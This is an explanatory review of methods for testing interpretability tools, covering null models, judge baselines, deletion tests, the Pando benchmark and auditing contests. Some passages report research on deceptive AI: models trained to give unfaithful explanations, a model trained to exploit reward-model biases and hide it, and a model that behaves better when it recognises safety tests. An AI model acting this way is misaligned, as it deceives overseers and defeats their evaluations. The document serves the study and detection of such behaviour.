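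Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, studied networks trained to solve equations from physics and looked for the individual terms of each equation in the activations. These networks take only position and time as inputs, so even an untrained one computes smooth functions of them, which can resemble physical quantities. The researchers therefore compared each network with two kinds of null, untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and gave every null network its own sparse autoencoder and probes. A finding counted only if it beat 95% of the null results. In a network trained on the Burgers equation, which can describe shock waves, a probe explained 66% of the variation in the diffusion term, while 95% of the null networks stayed below 8%.

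Patil and colleagues also show how a null can be too easy to beat. Shuffling a physical quantity's values across positions and times destroys its smoothness, so every quantity they studied passed that test comfortably. Because smoothness alone was enough to pass, the test didn't show that the network had learned the quantity.

A control network can also differ from the trained network in ways unrelated to the claim being tested. Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia networks with two kinds of random network. Networks with Pythia's original starting weights looked less like the trained ones than networks whose random weights had the same average size and spread as the trained weights. They suspect that the scale of the weights explains this. A researcher who used only the starting weights as a control could mistake a difference in scale for a sign of learning.

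### Testing the judge

Human judges can score above chance even when an explanation gives them almost no information. In a common test, people see images that strongly activate a unit and images that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking. Guessing would give 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could still rule out an answer by working out what the unit did not respond to.

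An earlier study had rated ResNet-50 as more interpretable than ViT-B/32, by 83% to 80%. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the order. That gap is barely larger than the sampling error in the baselines, so it is weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable, but it does show that the raw scores were not comparable.

Automated judging needs the same check. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reconstructed the marks in 1,001 stored runs of fuzzing, the test in which a language model checks marked tokens against a label. Texts that activated the feature had 1.9 marks on average, and texts that did not had 3.6. A rule that counted the marks, without using the label or the text, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen built this rule using the number of marks in the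 non-activating texts. A version without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

The language models may not have used the pattern. Removing it left one judge's scores about the same, and labels from the wrong features had scored close to chance in Paulo's tests. Chen also does not show that published rankings of sparse autoencoders are wrong. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label if a rule can do better without reading it, so Chen recommends reporting the best such rule beside every score. Shuffling the labels is another useful control. On texts without these clues, one judge's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it was given the correct labels and at 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones.

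### Picking the best cases

Suppose a tool produces a picture for each of a network's 1,000 units, and 5% of the pictures look meaningful by chance. A random network will then give about 50 pictures that look meaningful. If the trained network gives 80, that is about 30 more than expected by chance.

| | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Units examined | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attractive units | 50 | 80 |
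| Attractive units in a figure of the ten best | 10 | 10 |

A figure of the ten best units cannot distinguish the two networks, because both have more than enough to fill it, but the full counts can. If the units are independent, the random network's count has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7, so the trained network's 80 is more than four standard deviations above 50. Training very probably made a difference, but the counts don't show which units it affected. If chance still produces 50 attractive units in the trained network, a unit picked at random from the 80 has a 5 in 8 chance of being one of them.

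Bennett and colleagues warn of a separate error, selecting cases and measuring them with the same data. Chance probably raised the scores of the ten best units on the texts or images used to choose them, so their average there will be too high. Scoring them again on new data avoids this.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to separate lucky features from real ones. The study took the 512 most active features from a dictionary of 32,768 and asked which ones helped to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Each feature got an artificial twin, called a knockoff, which had similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the answer. A classifier received both, and Enkhbayar computed

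W = |β| − |β′|

where β is the weight the classifier gave to the real feature and β′ the weight it gave to the knockoff. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by a wide margin therefore estimates how many won by that margin through luck. Enkhbayar set the margin so that about 10% of the selected features at most should be false, and selected 129.

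The guarantee is only approximate here because Enkhbayar modelled the features with a normal distribution, which fits poorly when a feature is often exactly zero. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% of the features as noise, but a feature can miss a strict threshold and still carry some information. A link between a feature and sentiment does not show that the network uses the feature.

### Random samples, blind judges and fixed settings

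*Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for interpreting the inner structure of networks, called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". It accepted chosen examples as illustrations but recommended that researchers also evaluate tools on randomly sampled neurons. A random sample shows how often a tool's output looks as good as the published examples.

Raters should not know where each output came from, because they may rate a random network's features more harshly if they expect the network to be meaningless. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) showed raters randomly sampled features in random order and mostly hid which autoencoder and layer each came from. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had four people and two AI models rate pictures of 100 random features without knowing which method had made them. Mixing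 in features from a random network, as Bolukbasi's group mixed in random directions, would also measure how often raters see meaning that did not come from training.

Display settings can favour readable output before anyone judges the results. In feature visualisation, a program adjusts an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The simplest version often produces fine patterns that activate the neuron but mean nothing to a person, so researchers change the procedure to suppress them. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* notes that researchers keep these changes only when the pictures become more intelligible. The pictures are still a good source of hypotheses, but researchers can't use them to test whether neurons have learned intelligible features, because the procedure was tuned to make the pictures look intelligible. A fair test would fix the settings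 first and use the same ones on the random control model.

Researchers can also preregister a study by recording their hypotheses, settings and standard of success before they see the results. Patil's group made five predictions about three new equations before training the networks. All five held, and in one case a probe explained 99% of the variation in a diffusion term, compared with 15% for the null networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, set numerical thresholds in advance so that nobody could quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

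*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) responds to the worry that such rules would prevent unexpected discoveries. Researchers may still explore, as long as they label the results as exploratory. Because someone could run many trials first and preregister only the version that worked, the paper's template also includes a history of pilot tests.

Papers also need to report failures. If 5% of attempts succeed by chance, five reported successes could be chance results from 100 attempts. Chen, for example, preregistered a test of whether the clues in the test data had changed the ranking of features, and reported that the test did not show that they had.

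### What a null test leaves open

A tool can pass a control test on a random model and still give wrong explanations. *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention* (2022) applied its labelling method to a network with random weights, got very low scores, and concluded that the method explains only what a network has captured. The low scores show that the method does not produce good labels for just any network, but its labels for a trained network could still be inaccurate.

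Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example of two explanations that a null test could not separate. A translation model has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine Spanish article "el". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. Even if the null test found no such neuron in any random network, both explanations would remain. Researchers would need sentences about female doctors, or about men in other jobs, to decide between them.

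If either of two pathways in a network is enough to produce a behaviour, researchers searching for the circuit may find only one and present it as the explanation. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" treats this ambiguity as a deeper problem than false positives and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well.

A badly chosen control can also make a sound tool look bad. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that clusters of activity were easier to interpret than single neurons, but that the same gap existed in an untrained network. The clusters can still be meaningful, because untrained image networks already represent images in useful ways. Simple properties such as colour predicted activity in the untrained network, but after training the type of object was a better predictor.

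Whether a null is fair therefore depends on the claim. Finding a similar feature in a random network is a serious objection to the claim that training taught the network to detect red, but not to the weaker claim that a feature responds to red, since the random network's feature may respond to red too. Null tests are also unnecessary for exploratory work that only aims to suggest hypotheses, as "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" acknowledges.

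## Tests by prediction, intervention and known answers

Three kinds of test go beyond null models by comparing an explanation with what the model does:

- **Prediction:** does the explanation help someone predict the model's output on new inputs?
- **Intervention:** does the output change when somebody changes the thing that the explanation names?
- **Known answers:** does the tool recover a rule that researchers trained into the model themselves?

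An unappealing explanation can pass the tests of prediction, intervention and known answers. In the loan example, an officer who is given "postcode" as the reason for a refusal will correctly predict that the model will also refuse a rich applicant from the same street, while an officer given "income too low" will not. Changing the postcode changes the decision, and anyone who had built the model to decide by postcode would know that the postcode explanation was right.

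### Predicting what a classifier will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heat maps help people predict an image classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after filtering, kept about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some saw only the images and answers. Others also saw heat maps from one of six tools, but only while studying, so that the maps could not reveal answers during the test. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas, made without the classifier.

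The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without maps. A score above 1 therefore means that the maps helped:

| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
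| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The classifier in the first task told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. It misclassified about half of the images shown, so people who named the actual animal did badly at predicting its output. A map that marks the snow gives people the information they need to predict this classifier, even though the map looks like a mistake. People's predictions were right about 62% of the time on average without maps and 82% with Grad-CAM.

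In the second task, the classifier separated two plant families that most people cannot tell apart. Three tools gave a small but statistically significant benefit, including the plain gradient, which had hardly helped with the wolves. No tool helped people predict when a classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which parts of an image a classifier uses but not which features it detects there. Knowing that the classifier uses the ears doesn't help if the map doesn't show which ear shape matters.

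Scores on a common deletion test did not predict which tools would help. In the two tasks where maps were useful, some of the least useful tools had the best deletion scores. With only six tools, this is weak evidence of a trade-off between faithfulness and usefulness. The deletion test may have measured faithfulness badly, or people may have been unable to use some faithful maps. A prediction test with human participants still favours legible explanations, since a true explanation that nobody can follow will not improve anyone's predictions, but an explanation does not score well just because it sounds right.

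### Predicting the effect of an edit

A capable language model can work through less readable material than most people would tolerate. Karvonen and colleagues used such models as predictors in a study that found NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs did not help to explain natural behaviour. They had an AI investigator search a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, edit the prompts and sample 30 new responses to each edit. These experiments produced claims of the form "this edit will change how often the behaviour occurs". They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. The false claims were also plausible, because the investigator had thought them worth testing.

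The predictor read the original transcript and a claim about Gemma-3-27B, then gave the probability that the claim was true. It could use one of the tools up to five times. The table shows how often it would give a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
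|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The tools influenced the predictors, but not always for the better. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated function. The NLA's descriptions referred to listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor accepted this plausible explanation and wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had leaned towards the right answer.

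NLA output generally made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. The model's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors intervene on the model, because that would have amounted to running the experiment. Nobody knows how well a perfect reader of activations could do without intervening. The result also covers only behaviour that a prompt edit can explain, which may not be what these tools are best at.

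A prediction test can also grade written explanations directly. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, studied AI players of Crafter, a survival game. One was trained to look for diamonds, another to hoard items and a third to avoid attacking monsters. A language model explained a player's decision, and another turned the explanation into five predictions, such as what the player would do if it had no iron. The researchers then edited the game and ran the player to check each prediction.

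| Source of the explanation | Fluency | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of tool outputs | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Language model | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Language model, told to reflect on its draft | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Language model, with claims tested on the player | 0.97 | 0.46 |

The dashboard was much less fluent than the ordinary language model but did slightly better on predictions. Only testing the claims on the player improved predictions by much, and most still failed. Kim and colleagues warn that on familiar datasets an explanation can pass such a test just by describing how the task is usually done. "Income too low" would then pass whenever the bank's model agreed with ordinary lending practice.

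### Deleting and restoring parts of an image

In a deletion test, researchers remove parts of an image in the order that a heat map ranks them, starting with the most important, and plot the classifier's confidence as they go. If the ranking is good, confidence falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that an image shows a tabby cat, and the researchers remove a quarter of the image at a time:

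| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Map A does better, regardless of which map looks more like a cat. An insertion test instead starts with an empty image and restores the most important parts first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

The difficulty with removing part of an input is that something must replace it. A photograph covered in black squares is unlike the classifier's training images, so the classifier's confidence may fall because the image is strange, even if the missing pixels did not matter. The choice of filler can also favour a tool. Colin and colleagues note that a tool that works by blanking out pixels has an advantage if the test blanks them out in the same way.

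In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove and retrain (ROAR). Researchers delete the pixels a tool ranks highest from all the images, then train a new classifier on what is left. Because the new classifier has been trained on images with gaps, a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several tools did little better on this test than a random ranking of pixels.

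However, the retrained classifier may use evidence that the original ignored. In the loan example, a new model trained without postcodes would learn to use income, because incomes differ between neighbourhoods. If its accuracy stayed high, the test would suggest that postcodes had not mattered, although the original model used nothing else. The gaps left by removing pixels can also carry information, since a blank area shaped like a bird still suggests a bird. ROAR is therefore better at showing which pixels contain information about the label than at showing which ones a particular network used.

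Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the filler matters. They used a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three groups: no lesion, benign and malignant. They replaced image patches with black, with white or with the lowest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the scan unchanged but prevents the network from using the chosen patches. The table shows areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

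| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best tool barely beat a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all three tools were far ahead of random. The black patches probably disturbed the classifier so much that their position hardly mattered. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the tools changed rank, but the top two swapped places by less than the margin of error. The choice between black patches and masking had a much clearer effect on whether a tool looked better than chance.

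Comparisons can also be unfair if only some tools make a separate map for each class. Grad-CAM does, while plain attention rollout makes one map for all classes. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than attention rollout's 0.413. The study used one classifier, which was right only 57% of the time, so the order of the tools may differ elsewhere.

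An intervention test should therefore check that changing something named in the explanation affects the output more than an equally large change to something else, and that this holds for more than one kind of change.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building models whose rules they know. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each input had ten named fields, and each model followed a hidden decision tree, a series of questions about one to four of those fields, such as whether the estimated risk was above 70.

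The models also differed in how they explained their decisions. In one example, a model decided whether to break a safety policy based on the level of oversight, whether logging was on, and the estimated risk. A model trained to be faithful would cite these factors in its explanation, while an unfaithful one would make the same decisions but cite the user's authorisation and trust score, and the complexity of the request. A third group had no training in giving explanations.

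This design addresses what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If a model will reveal its rule when asked, an auditor with an interpretability tool may succeed because of what the model said, and the tool may get the credit. Let D be the examples of the model's decisions that an auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's output. The auditor has to predict the decision Y on a new input X. Zhong and colleagues proved that adding W can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

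√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the decision to everything the auditor already has. If it adds nothing, the gain is zero. If it adds 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. A faithful explanation leaves little information for a tool to add.

In the experiment, GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of one tool, and wrote down the rule it thought the model followed. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows its accuracy in per cent, averaged over trees of all sizes:

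| Added to the ten examples | No explanation training | Faithful models | Unfaithful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models gave faithful explanations of their own behaviour, asking for those explanations worked best. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods added about 3 to 5 points, and relevance patching did better than the plain gradient. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

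The gradient-based methods helped more with naming the right fields than with predicting decisions. For models with no explanation training, the F1 score for naming the fields was 78.4% with relevance patching, 63.2% with SAE features and 61.6% with the examples alone. Knowing the fields is not enough to predict every decision, because a tree that uses four fields has 15 questions, each with its own threshold or value.

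Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' raw scores on the car-buying models. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% of the variation in the plain gradient's. It explained 2% for the logit lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into words, while which field was being scored explained 47%. The logit lens mostly showed what the input contained rather than how the model used it. SAE scores were no better than chance at separating the fields that mattered from those that didn't.

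The plain gradient produces speckled pictures, which led researchers to prefer guided backpropagation. In Pando, a language model read the gradient as a list of numbers, so its appearance as a picture did not matter.

The gain from gradients is still modest. A simple program that didn't use the models' internals, but was designed with the knowledge that their rules were decision trees, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, about as well as the plain gradient. Using the models' internals helped more when evidence was scarce, and relevance patching added about 10 points when GPT-5.1 was given only three examples.

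### Auditing contests

An auditing contest tests a whole investigation. Researchers train a hidden motive into a model, and people or AI agents try to discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited such biases.

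Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor, with different sets of tools. Auditors with an NLA succeeded more often when they had no access to the training data, and they also did better when they could search all of it. The NLA did not help when the auditor could search only the early training text, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately.

SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive behind those habits. NLAs revealed the motive more often but did not significantly increase the number of habits that auditors found.

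The NLA may have benefited from starting as a copy of the altered model and from two other choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to a layer where earlier researchers had already found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer produced text about individual biases but not about reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to pick. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They had reasons for this and checked the new rule against 22 reports they graded by hand, but it favours tools that provide such evidence.

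Karvonen and colleagues question how much NLAs add even when they point to the right cause. They described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente's group had investigated with NLAs, including the replies in Russian, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. For each behaviour, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier.

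### What the tests can miss

A planted rule may be easier to find than a natural one. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning often leaves unusual content in a model's activations. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for active concepts that the prompt doesn't mention. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, and the activations represent it along with many other things. A tool that performs best in an auditing contest may therefore fail in ordinary use.

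Zhong and colleagues argue that bad results on planted rules are still informative, because a tool that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is reasonable but not certain, because their SAEs came from a public collection made for the original Gemma model and may have lacked features for the rules that fine-tuning added. Karvonen's study used unaltered models, so its SAEs did not have this disadvantage, but they did not help either.

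Prediction tests have a different weakness, because an explanation can predict a model's decisions without being faithful. "The bank refuses people from poor areas" would predict most of the loan model's decisions, although the model has no information about poverty. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour. It became about as accurate as Opus 4.8, but a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen did just as well. Qwen's accuracy was therefore no evidence that its predictions drew on its own internal workings. A good prediction test includes cases where rival explanations give different predictions, such as a rich applicant from a poor area.

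People can also learn to beat any fixed test. The review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to serve its purpose less well once people optimise for it. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours and $600 optimising an auditor for the car-buying models. After 78 attempts, the auditor was more accurate than relevance patching by 2.0 points on those models, 1.4 points on the other decisions and 0.8 points on models that explained themselves falsely. These differences are within the margin of error, but they illustrate why a test needs cases that the developers did not use.

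### Should practical tasks decide?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) proposed judging interpretability work mainly by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress towards making AI safe. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely SAEs rebuild activations. In hindsight, they thought these scores had taught them little, because nobody knew how small an error was small enough. They learned more from testing whether classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, a prediction that turned out to be mostly false.

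Their main example of success came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave on existing safety tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The team now recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only if those fail.

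In a comment on the post, one reader objected that great discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them, and that Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would lead to. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more specifically that researchers who follow this advice do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with methods that avoid it, and that the projects that survive will be those that improve a metric, even if they explain nothing. It cites NLAs, which can describe thoughts that the activations don't contain, and concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving the metric.

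The critic is right that the Sonnet result shows control more than understanding, since the direction could work without anyone knowing how the model recognises a test. But researchers can also measure understanding. Pando scores auditors on whether they name the right fields as well as whether they predict the decisions, and the benefit showed more clearly in the first score. Nanda and colleagues do not say that more ambitious work should stop. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as separate orientations with their own goals and trade-offs.

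Both camps have reason to want tests that a plausible but unfaithful tool can fail. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They mention an SAE refusal feature that researchers found in chat data but that did not carry over to web text.

### A short protocol

The tests work best together because each has different blind spots. Applied in this order, they would have caught most of the faults in the six tools much earlier:

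| Step | What it would have caught |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down what the explanation predicts and what would refute it. | Neuron labels such as "related to pizza", which are too vague to be wrong |
| 2. Run the tool on a null model. | Guided backpropagation's picture of a bird from a network with random weights; SAE features that were almost as easy to label in random networks |
| 3. Change what the explanation names, then make an equally large change elsewhere. | Large attention weights on words that hardly affected the answer |
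| 4. Have someone predict new cases with and without the explanation, including cases where rival explanations disagree. | The label "days of the week" on a neuron that ignores "Thursday"; reasoning that defended option B whichever answer it stood for |
| 5. Try the tool where the answer is known, including on models that explain themselves falsely. | Attention weights that hid the use of gender; invented names in NLA descriptions |
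| 6. Choose the most legible of the tools that pass. | The choice of guided backpropagation for its clean pictures before anyone had tested them |

The fifth step is hard to apply to claims about a model's unstated suspicions, such as an NLA's statement that the model thinks it is being tested. Tests of these claims therefore rely mostly on the third step.
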